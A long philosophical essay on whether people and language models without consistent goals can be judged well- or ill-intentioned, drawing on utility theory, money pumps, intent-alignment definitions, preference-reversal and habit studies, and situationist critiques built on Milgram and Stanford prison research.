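# Judging the Intentions of People Who Lack Consistent Goals, and of Language Models

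## Why it is puzzling to judge people who have no consistent goals

People judge one another to be well-meaning, trustworthy or malicious, and use these judgments to decide whom to forgive, hire or leave in charge of their children. Calling someone well-meaning seems to imply that a fairly steady aim or attitude lies behind what she does, but many people show little of that steadiness.

Anna, a hypothetical nurse, patiently answers a confused patient's question for the ninth time, but snaps at her husband when he asks something twice. Each January she resolves to phone her mother on Sundays, and by March she has stopped. She gives money to a hospice when its leaflet shows a face, but throws the leaflet away when it shows a table of figures. Her colleagues, husband and mother each know some of this, and all of them would say that she means well. Most people who heard the whole story would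 probably agree. It is harder to say what they would be agreeing about, since her actions don't share a single aim.

### What consistent goals would be

Economists and decision theorists have a strict standard for consistent goals. A utility function gives each outcome a score such that the agent always chooses the option with the highest expected score. An option's expected score is the average of its possible outcomes' scores, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if Anna gives a quiet evening 10 and a quarrel 0, a plan with a 70% chance of a quiet evening and a 30% chance of a quarrel has an expected score of 7, so she will choose it over any plan with an expected score of 6. An agent is goal-incoherent when no single stable utility function can explain all of its choices.

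The simplest goal-incoherent agent chooses in a circle. Suppose Anna is looking at three flats:

| Flat | Rent | Light | Journey to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lowest | middling | longest |
| B | middling | worst | shortest |
| C | highest | best | middling |

If she picks whichever flat is better on more points, she picks A over B (for rent and light), B over C (for rent and journey) and C over A (for light and journey). Each choice makes sense on its own, but no set of scores can produce all three, because u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A) would make u(A) greater than itself. If she holds the lease on C and an agent charges £10 for each swap, she will pay to move to B, then to A, then back to C, and end up where she started with £30 less. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

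John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s exactly when an agent's preferences fit a utility function. As Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out their result, the preferences must meet four conditions, and any agent that meets them will do:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y in the agent's eyes, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
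- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does so when an equal chance of some further option Z dilutes both.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other such gamble is worse.

Anna's circle breaks transitivity, but a person's preferences can also violate completeness. Thornley imagines someone who must choose between a Fabergé egg and the return of a long-lost wedding album, and who prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal piles of cash would make her prefer that pile. The dollar may well not change her mind, and then she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. So a person can lack a utility function without having circular preferences, because she has no fixed rate for trading some of the things she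 cares about against others.

The definition of goal-incoherence has to specify how finely to describe outcomes. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that any behaviour fits some utility function if the function can score whole histories of the world. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs his argument with a creature that only twitches on the ground. The creature maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever twitch it makes in each situation and 0 to anything else. Similarly, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not been money-pumped, since she wanted a few days in Paris. Ordinary talk of goals uses fairly coarse descriptions, on which flat A on Monday is the same thing as flat A on Tuesday, and on those descriptions people do count as goal-incoherent.

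### Three claims that cannot all be true

The trouble with Anna can be put as a conflict between three claims:

1. A verdict on a person's intentions needs stable goals for the verdict to be about.
2. People do not have stable goals.
3. Others are often right to call a person well-intentioned or ill-intentioned.

These three claims cannot all be true, and each is hard to reject. To say that Anna means well is partly to predict what she will do. If her aims at six in the evening gave no clue to her aims at nine the next morning, the phrase would seem to describe nothing. Yet it is common knowledge that people's aims do vary in this way, and psychologists have measured how choices shift with wording, habit and role. Denying that ordinary judgments of intention are accurate would also have serious consequences, because we rely on them. Criminal courts punish an intended killing more heavily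 than an accidental one, and people treat a friend who did harm while trying to help differently from one who meant to do harm.

There are three ways to resolve the puzzle. The first is to say that our ordinary judgments of people's intentions are mostly mistaken, and at best a convenient shorthand. The second is to show that people are more consistent than their quarrels and broken resolutions suggest, perhaps by looking at narrower situations. The third is to argue that we can judge people's intentions even if their goals aren't stable.

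The claims conflict only if "stable goals" means the same thing both times. People almost certainly lack a utility function, but it is much less clear that someone needs one before others can judge her intentions. She might need only an aim that lasts as long as the act, or a concern that comes up often enough to matter. She might also need much more than that.

### What exactly is on trial

Part of the difficulty is that "her intentions are good" can describe several different things. Suppose Anna hides her husband's car keys at a party because he has been drinking.

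One can judge the act by its intention, which is what the agent is trying to bring about by doing it. Anna is trying to stop her husband from driving. She needs to hold that aim only long enough to slip the keys into a drawer, and how she treats her mother has no obvious bearing on it.

One may instead judge the motive, which is the concern or reason that leads the agent to form the intention. Anna may be afraid that he will kill himself or somebody else. Or she may be angry with him and glad to humiliate him in front of their friends. Her intention is the same in both cases, but most people would think better of her if she acted out of fear for others and for him. To tell which motive she had, an observer would probably want to know more than the act shows, such as how she spoke to him afterwards and whether she has done this sort of thing before.

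A judgment of Anna's character covers much more of her behavior. Calling her a kind person credits her with a lasting disposition, so her patience on the ward and her snapping at home both count as evidence, and they support opposite conclusions. Her inconsistency is most obviously a problem for this kind of judgment. Someone might reply that kindness depends on how she acts on the whole, so a few bad evenings need not count for much.

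Finally, whether to trust Anna depends on the task. A ward sister who knew about the Sundays could reasonably trust her with the drug charts but not with a weekly telephone call. To be trusted with a task, a person seems to need to be steady in that task, but may not need to be steady in much else.

These judgments can differ for the same person. An unkind person can do a kind thing, and a kind person can be bad with money. If some of these judgments require more stable goals than others, the three-claim puzzle may have no single answer. Someone could accept that a verdict about character requires stable goals but deny that a verdict about the hidden keys does.

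### The same difficulty in AI alignment

AI researchers face a version of this puzzle when they ask whether a system is aligned, which means, roughly, whether it is on the side of the people it serves. One way to define alignment is by the system's goals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says the dominant approach in the field treats a system as aligned if it satisfies a person's preferences as far as possible, and represents those preferences with a utility function (or a "reward function", its counterpart in machine learning). Misalignment is then typically a mismatch between the utility function the system has learned and the one its makers intended. This approach has a problem with goal-incoherence, because a goal-incoherent system has no utility function to compare, and a goal-incoherent user has none for the system to match.

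Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, proposed a narrower definition, under which an AI system A is aligned with its operator H when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". His model is a human assistant who tries as hard as he can on H's behalf. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a bad side effect, or buy apples when H prefers oranges. He is still aligned, because he is trying to do what H wants and is only wrong about what that is. More knowledge would make him a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano had earlier used "the alignment problem" for the task of building systems that share human preferences or values, so the new definition shifted the criterion from having the right goals to trying to do what the operator wants. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property "intent alignment" and counted a system as misaligned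 if it is not trying to do what people want.

This definition does not seem to require a utility function, since human assistants are no more coherent than Anna. Read literally, it does not require a good motive either, since an assistant who serves H out of affection and one who does it for the salary are both trying. It does require some fact about what the system is trying to do, and Christiano concedes that it is unclear how to apply words such as "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. He rejects the quick answer that a system intends whatever its training optimised it for, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet fitness is not what humans are after. He finds "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a similar worry about the user, since it is unclear what alignment with a person means once her preferences change or conflict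 from one context to another. They would rather hold an AI assistant to the standards of a good assistant than to anyone's preferences, and those standards do not presuppose a user with consistent goals.

A further complication is that some systems do not pursue any particular goal for very long. Researchers have measured how the behaviour of language models varies with the prompt and with the character they are told to play. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, distinguishes AI systems that are misaligned because they narrowly pursue the wrong goal from those that are misaligned because they pursue no consistent goal. He expects the second kind to cause harms like those of industrial accidents and misinformation, and he associates the catastrophic scenarios with the first. The word "misaligned" covers both kinds, but few people would put Anna's lapses in the same category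 as a settled plan to do harm.

### Whether capable agents must become coherent

AI systems might lose their goal-incoherence as they become more capable. Some AI safety researchers have argued for something close to this for about fifteen years, and Thornley sets out their reasoning in three steps. First, theorems show that an agent who cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Second, sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies. Third, such systems will therefore be representable as maximisers of expected utility. If this were right, a judgment about an advanced system's goals would at least refer to something definite.

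Thornley objects that the theorems do not exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result concerns which preferences fit a utility function, not dominated strategies. The proponents have only money-pump arguments, which rest on assumptions that may be false. The person with the egg and the album could trade an egg and a dollar for the album, having no preference between them, and then trade the album for the egg alone, for the same reason, ending up a dollar down. But nothing in her preferences forces her to make both trades. She can always refuse options that she likes less than one she has already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy protects her from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences and never requires her to act against a preference. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the supposed theorem more precisely and proves that it is false in general.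 Thornley's proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and that she knows in advance which trades are coming, so it does not help Anna, whose preferences about flats are circular.

Grace defends a weaker conclusion, that incoherence creates a pressure towards coherence even if no theorem compels it. Her example is an automated assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership included. An outside observer could invent a utility function that fits these choices. But if the assistant actually likes gym membership and money, and weighs them differently each time, then both it and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses. Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure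 is. It has evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent over hundreds of thousands of years, and she notes that people persist in the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that no utility function allows. She adds that humans may be a poor guide to AI, since computers have quickly done things that took biological and cultural evolution far longer.

Humans are a counterexample to any claim that capability requires coherence. Sohl-Dickstein starts from the observation that they are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet and also "a hot mess", and he proposes that greater intelligence tends to bring less coherence. To test this, he had volunteers list 60 entities (animals and other organisms, well-known people, institutions and machine learning models). Five raters then ordered the entities by intelligence, and six others ordered them by coherence, meaning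 how well a single fixed utility function would explain their behaviour. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent.

This evidence is thin, as Sohl-Dickstein says himself. The eleven raters came from similar backgrounds, disagreed widely about coherence, and judged the models of early 2023. They may also have rated the more intelligent animals as less coherent only because a crow's goals are harder to make out than a sea anemone's. The evidence from humans is stronger, but it shows only that an agent can be as capable as a person without having a utility function. More intelligent agents might still examine their own conduct and make it more consistent, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges. He suggests that researchers watch for this and treat a joint rise in intelligence and coherence as a warning sign.

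## How unstable people's preferences, habits and roles are

"Goal-incoherent" describes anyone from a person who contradicts herself now and then to one who chooses at random. How much Anna's case complicates ordinary judgments depends on where real people fall in that range. The best measurements are of preferences, because economists can calculate how much money a contradictory choice costs. Evidence about habits comes from diaries, and evidence about roles is mostly anecdotal.

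### Preferences that reverse with the question

If a person has a utility function, it shouldn't matter how an experimenter asks about it. Someone who would rather play one bet than another should also put a higher price on it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets like the following:

| Bet | If it wins | If it loses | Average result |
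|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In one experiment, 173 male undergraduates looked at pairs of bets, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot, and said which they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket for each and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. The students had picked the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of them asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had picked the safe bet.

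On average, the students priced the safe bets 7 cents below their average result and the long shots $3.56 above it. A student who would rather play the safe bet in the table, but who prices both bets in line with these averages, would ask only $3.88 for it and $7.50 for the long shot. His choice implies that the safe bet has the higher utility. His prices imply that he values the long shot as much as $7.50 and the safe bet only as much as $3.88, so the long shot has the higher utility if he prefers more money to less, and no utility function fits both his choice and his prices.

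In 42.5% of cases the students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, and in 3.1% they did the opposite. Careless mistakes would go in both directions about equally often, so carelessness doesn't explain the reversals. The students also rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people evaluate bets differently when pricing them than when choosing between them. When people set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and compare the bets feature by feature. In a second experiment, 66 students stated the most they would pay for each of 88 bets. The size of the possible loss affected only their choices, and the size of the possible win affected only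 their offers. Reversals were less common here, because people overprice long shots less when buying than when selling, but 46 of the 66 students still reversed more often in the predicted direction than in the opposite one.

The third experiment had only 14 participants, all men, but it gave them repeated chances to be consistent. They played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. They made each choice and set each price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. Six of the men still reversed every time they could, and five did so sometimes. The experimenter then interviewed eleven of them and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after he described a money pump, in which he would sell them the long shot at their own price, swap it for the safe bet they said they preferred,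 and buy that back at their own, lower price. (At the prices above, each round would cost the student $3.62.) Two men refused to change anything. One participant explained that his valuation had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

Economists were initially unconvinced. David Grether and Charles Plott said they ran the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics, but according to Collins and James (2015), the reversals survived all their changes of method. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern when they offered the bets to customers of a Las Vegas casino. Later experimenters have reduced reversals more successfully, for instance by having people set prices in repeated auctions. So market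 experience probably makes people's preferences more consistent, but few of the important choices in a person's life come up repeatedly with feedback.

### How close people come to a utility function

Lichtenstein and Slovic picked their bets to provoke contradictions, so their reversal rates are weak evidence of how consistent people are in general. Choi, Kariv and colleagues measured that in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), with 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions online. In each one they chose a position on a straight line, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted. At the end it paid out one of the 25 rounds, at four points to the euro. The problem has the same form as dividing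 a budget between two goods, because the slope of the line sets the price of blue points in terms of red ones.

Suppose that in one round the budget line runs from 100 blue points to 50 red, and Anna takes 20 blue and 40 red. In another round it runs from 50 blue to 100 red, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red. In each round she turned down the bundle she chose in the other, though it would have used only 80% of her budget (in the first round, 40/100 + 20/50 = 0.8). If she always prefers more points to fewer, no utility function can explain both choices, because it would have to rank each bundle above the other.

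The efficiency index measures how serious such contradictions are. Ordinarily, picking bundle x over bundle y shows a preference for x if y cost no more than x at the time. The index relaxes this and counts a preference only if y cost no more than a fraction e of what x cost:

e × cost(x) ≥ cost(y)

As e gets smaller, fewer preferences count, so fewer contradictions remain. The person's score is the largest e, between 0 and 1, at which none remain. Anna scores 0.8, because when her budgets shrink to 80%, she can no longer afford either rejected bundle and have money left over. Someone who never contradicts herself scores 1.

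The Dutch participants averaged 0.881, so their budgets would have had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions. About 23% had no contradictions, and 45% scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian has suggested for counting somebody as close enough to a utility maximiser. As a benchmark, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who picked points on each line at random, and they averaged 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones.

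Older participants scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people on low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than people on high incomes. Households whose main financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19% more wealth than other households of similar income, education and family structure. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the index measures a general ability to make good decisions. The finding is a correlation from a modest sample (517 households in the main analysis), but it remained when they added controls for past income and other likely confounders.

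I would not read 0.881 as the consistency of people's choices in general, because the experiment was in some ways easy. Every round had the same form, so the experiment could not detect the reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found between choosing and pricing. The index also tests only whether the choices fit some complete and transitive ranking, which is less than von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions require. Foolish choices can still get a perfect score. Someone who put everything in the blue account every time would score 1, even if blue points were sometimes more expensive and the red account was just as likely to pay out. When Choi and colleagues adjusted the index to penalise such choices as well, the average fell to 0.733.

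### Acts that run on habit

An act done out of habit may have no current aim behind it. Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, review earlier research in which people's stated intentions predicted what they did in new or changing settings, but past behaviour was the better predictor of acts they had often repeated in a stable setting. To find out how common such acts are, the researchers gave students watches that chimed every hour and asked them to write down what they were doing, thinking and feeling at each chime. They counted an act as a habit if the student did it "just about every day" and usually in the same place.

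In the first study, 70 students kept the diary for a day and recorded one act at each chime, and 35% of the acts were habits. In the second, 209 students kept it for two days and listed everything they were doing at each chime, and 43% of the acts were habits. The second figure may be higher because people who can list only one act tend to leave out the things they do without thinking. In the first study, the students were thinking about something else during 60% of their habitual acts, compared with 29% of the others. The gap was smaller in the second study, at 51% and 36%.

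This definition of habit is loose. It would count a lecture that a student attends every morning and follows closely, and the students were thinking about what they were doing during at least 40% of their habitual acts. The high rate of habitual behavior doesn't seem to be limited to students. *Habits a repeat performance* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) reports a similar rate, about 45%, in student and community samples, and *Habits Across the Lifespan* (Quinn and Wood, 2005) reports no overall relation between age and how much people act from habit.

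The most recent estimate is much higher. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) distinguished whether habit starts an act from whether habit carries it through, which earlier estimates had not separated. Anna might set off for work because it is 7:40, without deciding to, or she might decide to visit a friend and then drive there without thinking about the gears. According to Particle.news' summary, *Nearly 90% of Daily Actions Are Performed Automatically, Study Finds*, 105 volunteers in the UK and Australia answered six prompts a day for a week, producing 3,755 reports. Habit had started 65% of the acts and carried through 88%. The rise from 43% probably reflects the change of method more than any change in people, since the researchers asked people how automatic their acts were instead of inferring it from frequency and place.

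Most of these habits seem to serve people's purposes. In the same study, 46% of acts were both habitual and intended. In AlphaGalileo's press release *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), the co-author Grace Vincent says that habits match intentions most of the time, so people can set up a good habit and let it run. If "habitual" in the 46% refers to how the act started, then roughly a fifth of all acts (65% minus 46%) started from habit without the person intending them. This is my best estimate of how much daily conduct departs from people's aims because of habit, and it depends on volunteers reporting their intentions accurately.

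Mazar and Wood (2022) found that people tend to explain their behaviour by inner states, such as moods, even when habit predicts it as well or better. So observers who ask someone why they did something may hear a motive that the person came up with afterwards.

### Different standards in different roles

A person's standards can also change between parts of her life, so that a consideration that weighs heavily with her in one part counts for nothing in another. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre calls this compartmentalisation in *Social Structures and Their Threats to Moral Agency* (1999). His example comes from a study of moral decision-making in the American electric power industry, in which he played a small part in the 1970s. Executives gave somewhat different answers to what was really the same question, apparently without realising it, depending on whether they took themselves to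 be speaking as executives, parents or citizens. They could treat lower power consumption as a serious option when they answered as consumers or citizens, but hardly could when they answered as executives.

On MacIntyre's account, each sphere of modern life has its own norms about which considerations are relevant, and people learn to switch norms as they move between spheres. The executive who ignores the case for using less power does so because his role excludes it, not because he has weighed and rejected it. MacIntyre thinks that someone who has only the standards of her various roles is not fully a moral agent, since she has no position from which to criticise any of the roles. She lacks integrity, which for him means refusing to be one kind of person in one setting and quite another elsewhere.

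MacIntyre describes a railway official, J, who learned early in his career that what the trains carried was none of his business. J later scheduled trains that took Jews to extermination camps, and afterwards said that he had not known and that it had not been his job to know. MacIntyre still holds J responsible, because J had helped to make himself the kind of person who did not ask.

The finding about the executives is weak evidence about how common divided standards are. It was a by-product of research on something else, and MacIntyre uses it to illustrate a claim about modern society that would need far more support. The pattern does seem easy to recognise, though. Anna's patience at work and her temper at home fit it well, if the norms of nursing lead her to see a repeated question as a symptom and nothing at home does.

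### Ratings of coherence in people, institutions and machines

None of these methods makes it easy to compare a person with a government department or a language model. Sohl-Dickstein wanted to make such comparisons in his 2023 pilot, in which raters generally judged more intelligent entities to be less coherent. Four volunteers listed the models, organisms, people and institutions, so that he could not pick convenient examples himself. The raters did not know his hypothesis. They all had or were working towards a PhD, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

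The raters also judged machine learning models to be far less coherent than living creatures of about the same intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests evolution might explain the difference, because extra intelligence would persist in a species only if the animals used it. He adds that comparisons across categories are especially shaky. At least one rater ranked every organisation above every individual human for intelligence, because organisations consist of humans.

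Even so, I think the pilot can show very little about how coherent anything is. The raters reported what they already believed rather than observing behaviour, and scientists who have read about human irrationality may well rank clever animals and people as incoherent for that reason. The question also combined how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how self-consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A creature of habit might do well on the last and badly on the first. Combining these questions may be why the raters agreed closely about intelligence and hardly at all about coherence. A ranking also gives only an order, so the ranks could look the same whether every entity on the list were highly coherent or none were. For a follow-up, Sohl-Dickstein proposes a sharper definition, a wider pool of raters and simpler comparisons between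 two entities at a time.

### Inconsistency and sensible adjustment

Some apparent instability is just people responding to differences that matter. Anna wears a coat in January and not in July, and a judge may lend her daughter money but refuse to hear her daughter's case. As Shah's argument about the twitching creature showed, one can make any behaviour look consistent by describing the circumstances finely enough, so there has to be some limit on which differences count. A reasonable test is whether the person, seeing the two cases side by side, would accept the difference between them as a reason to treat them differently.

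By that standard most preference reversals are real inconsistencies. The bets and the odds stayed the same, and nine of the eleven men whom Lichtenstein and Slovic's experimenter interviewed changed at least one answer, though he pressed them harder the longer they held out, so some may have changed their answers just to please him. Lichtenstein and Slovic still don't call the behaviour irrational, because rough methods of pricing save effort and do little harm in a world that isn't designed to exploit them. The contradictions in the Dutch data are harder to classify. Some probably came from slips or rules of thumb, but Choi and colleagues point out that a person's point of reference may also shift from round to round, in which case her choices can contradict one another even though each made sense when she made it.

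Habits mostly pass the test, but they fail it when circumstances change and the person keeps acting the same way. Whether roles pass depends on the case. If Anna thought about it, she would probably say that a confused patient has a better excuse for repeating himself than her husband does, and she might still be ashamed of snapping. MacIntyre doesn't report that anyone pointed out the executives' conflicting answers to them, so it's unclear whether they would have defended the difference.

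People's choices and habits still show a good deal of order. On the efficiency index, the average Dutch participant was about two-thirds of the way from random choice to perfect consistency (0.222 of a possible 0.341). The inconsistencies also have a pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the direction of the preference reversals before they ran their experiment. Habits add more order, since a large share of what people do today is what they did yesterday in the same place. Someone who knew the settings in which Anna spends her week could probably predict much of what she does. Whether she would be kind or honest in an unfamiliar setting may be harder to predict, and experiments on obedience and helping have led some philosophers to much bleaker conclusions about such cases.

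## The argument that most people are neither good nor bad

Situationism is the view that conduct depends more on the situation, and less on character, than people suppose. It comes from social psychology, and in the 1990s several philosophers used it to criticize virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from lasting traits such as courage and honesty. Gilbert Harman (1999) and Doris (2002), in *Lack of Character*, drew on it to question whether most people have such traits. Vranas (2004), in *The Indeterminacy Paradox*, argued that most people are neither good nor bad, nor anything in between.

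### Dimes, hurry and helping

In the early 1970s the psychologists Isen and Levin hid dimes in some public telephones in American shopping malls. As each caller left the booth, a woman working with them dropped a folder of papers. According to a review of Doris's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, 87% of the callers who had found a dime stopped to help her, against 4% of the others. Darley and Batson sent students at Princeton Theological Seminary to the next part of a study, past a man in apparent distress. Among students who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, against 10% of those in a great hurry. Kristjánsson (2008), in *An Aristotelian Critique of Situationism*, adds that it made no significant difference whether the student was on his way to give a talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan.

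Finding a dime is no reason to help a stranger, so a kind person's kindness shouldn't depend on it. Doris concludes, in what he admits is a crude summary, that "people typically lack character". He rejects what he calls globalism, the view that someone with a trait shows it across many kinds of situation and whenever the same kind of situation recurs, and that people's good traits tend to go together, so that an honest person is probably also compassionate. Doris accepts that people have local traits, such as being reliably honest at work but not at home. He also doesn't deny that people have consistent attitudes, goals and values, and finds inconsistency only in the behaviour that expresses them. Harman went further. *A Response to Harman* quotes him as writing that there may even be "no such thing as character".

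The dime study had only 41 callers, and Blevins and Murphy (1974) and Weyant and Clark (1977) did not find the effect when they repeated it. Kristjánsson also points out that leaving a stranger to pick up her own papers is hardly a serious moral failing. The seminarian study had only 40 participants, and the 63% and 10% come from groups of eight and ten students. Nobody seems to have published a close repeat on a large scale, so although hurry may well matter, the size of its effect is very uncertain.

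### The evidence that most people are fragmented

Vranas doesn't need small influences to have large effects. His argument has two premises:

1. Most people are fragmented.
2. Anyone who is fragmented is indeterminate.

It follows that most people are indeterminate, meaning that they are neither good, nor bad, nor in between. A person is fragmented if she acts or would act deplorably in many situations and admirably in many others. An act is deplorable if it is seriously blameworthy, and admirable if it is highly praiseworthy. "Many" means an indefinitely large number of widely different situations.

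Anna has done nothing deplorable in this sense, since snapping at her husband is only a minor fault. But the definition also counts what she would do in situations she has never faced, and Vranas uses experiments to find this out.

Vranas's main evidence for deplorable behaviour is Stanley Milgram's work on obedience at Yale in the early 1960s. Milgram's volunteers believed they were helping with a study of memory. They were told to give another volunteer, the "learner", an electric shock for each wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising by 15 each time to a maximum of 450. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake. In the variant that Vranas uses, the learner mentions a slight heart condition, withdraws his consent at 150 volts, screams as the voltage rises and falls silent after 330. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on, up to four times. Of the 40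 participants, 80% went at least halfway, to 225 volts, and 65% went to the end. In a later questionnaire, about 80% of participants said they had been certain or highly confident that the shocks were painful. Vranas multiplies 80% by 80% and concludes that about 64% went at least halfway while believing the shocks were real.

He then considers the possible excuses that the pace was fast, that each step was only slightly worse than the one before, and that participants trusted the scientist in charge. To answer all of these, he imagines a version in which a fault makes the shocks real without the experimenter's knowledge. Continuing would surely be deplorable in that version, and everyone who obeyed in the actual experiment would also obey in it, because the two look the same to the participant.

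The multiplication assumes that people who believed the shocks were real obeyed as often as people who doubted it. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) casts doubt on this. It reports, from an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, that in 18 of 23 variations the participants who fully believed gave weaker shocks on average than the others did. This alone can't overturn Vranas's conclusion that a majority both believed and went halfway, because if 80% believed and 80% went halfway, at least 60% did both.

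The bigger question is how many participants believed the set-up. According to Gizmodo's *How many people really went through with the Milgram Experiment*, Gina Perry traced participants, reread the notes and put the share at about half, where Milgram had claimed 75%. If she is right, at most half of the participants both believed and obeyed. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) reports that in 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions, most of the obedient participants said they had continued because they thought the learner wasn't really being harmed. But researchers writing in Scientific American reanalysed Milgram's data and found that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the set-up.

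Neither set of statements is very reliable. People who have just shocked a screaming man have a reason to say that they never thought he was in danger, and people who have just learned of a deception may not want to seem uncooperative by saying they saw through it. In any case, Vranas has a partial answer, which is that someone who only suspects that the shocks are fake still should not take the risk.

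Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, describes an analysis by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy of 136 recorded sessions. None of the fully obedient participants followed the memory test's procedure throughout. They broke it in 48.4% of their shock sequences, while those who eventually refused broke it in 30.6% of theirs before they stopped. The obedient participants' most common violation was reading out the next question while the learner was screaming, so he could not hear it and was bound to get it wrong. Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that the experimenter's silence about the broken rules was coercive, which would partly excuse the participants. One could also think the violations make their conduct worse, since it no longer served any science. The tapes don't settle this, because they don't reveal motives.

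Milgram's obedience results are easier to reproduce than to interpret. Vranas cites studies that found high rates of obedience in Australia, Germany, Jordan, South Africa and elsewhere, though the rate depends heavily on the set-up. Only 30% of participants gave every shock when they had to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate, and Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) note that a clear majority did so in only some of Milgram's conditions. This variation doesn't undermine Vranas's argument, which requires only some situations in which most people behave badly.

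His other example of deplorable behaviour is much weaker. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo and colleagues at Stanford picked 24 men screened for emotional stability and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. The guards insulted the prisoners, made them clean toilets with their bare hands, and treated food, sleep and the use of a toilet as privileges. Four prisoners became so distressed in the first few days that the researchers released them. Zimbardo described about a third of the guards as consistently hostile, while a few did the prisoners small favours. Vranas still says all the guards behaved deplorably, because each was abusive at some point and the milder ones never stepped in.

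Critics objected as early as 1975 that the guards may simply have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Vranas replies that the worst abuse happened on night shifts, when the guards thought nobody was watching. Later archival work weakens this reply. In 2019 the French researcher Thibault Le Texier reported that the guards had received precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners and did not know that they were themselves subjects of the study. He also found that Zimbardo's team had drawn on a mock prison that Zimbardo's students ran a few months earlier, which Vranas cites as separate support. Guards behaved differently in two later prison studies with different procedures. They were less extreme at the University of New South Wales, where the rules forbade harassment, and in the BBC's study the prisoners eventually overcame them. The Stanford study shows that young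 men will mistreat others in a role that encourages it, but not that nearly everyone would.

Vranas relies on a study by Clark and Word for his evidence of admirable behaviour. They staged an accident at Florida State University around 1972. A student who had just taken a test walked past a laboratory full of high-voltage signs and saw a flash, and a technician cried out and collapsed across some wires. All but one of the students helped, and about 71% of the helpers did so directly by separating the man from the equipment. Around 64% of these direct helpers had no training or experience with electronics, and many touched him with their hands. Most of those who touched him said they had acted too quickly to think of the danger. Vranas argues that they deserve credit anyway, because in many emergencies stopping to think wastes time the victim doesn't have. A nearly identical experiment gave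 similar results, but the participants were all male college students. Vranas also cites experiments in which bystanders stopped a staged theft.

### Where the figure of 71% comes from

If most people act deplorably in each of many situations, it doesn't follow that most people act deplorably in many of them, because it might be different people each time. But Vranas proves a theorem that sets a minimum on how many people must misbehave often. Suppose 75% of people misbehave in each of three million situations. The share who misbehave in more than a third of them is smallest if 62.5% of people misbehave every time and the other 37.5% do so in exactly a third of the situations (62.5% + 37.5% × 1/3 = 75%). So at least 62.5% of people must misbehave in more than a third of the situations.

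In general, if p is the average share of people who misbehave in a situation, t is the share of situations that someone must exceed to count, and k is the average share in which the people who count misbehave, then the share of people who count is at least

(p − t) / (k − t)

If the list of situations is long enough, even a very large number of them is a tiny share of the list, so t is close to zero and the bound is close to p/k.

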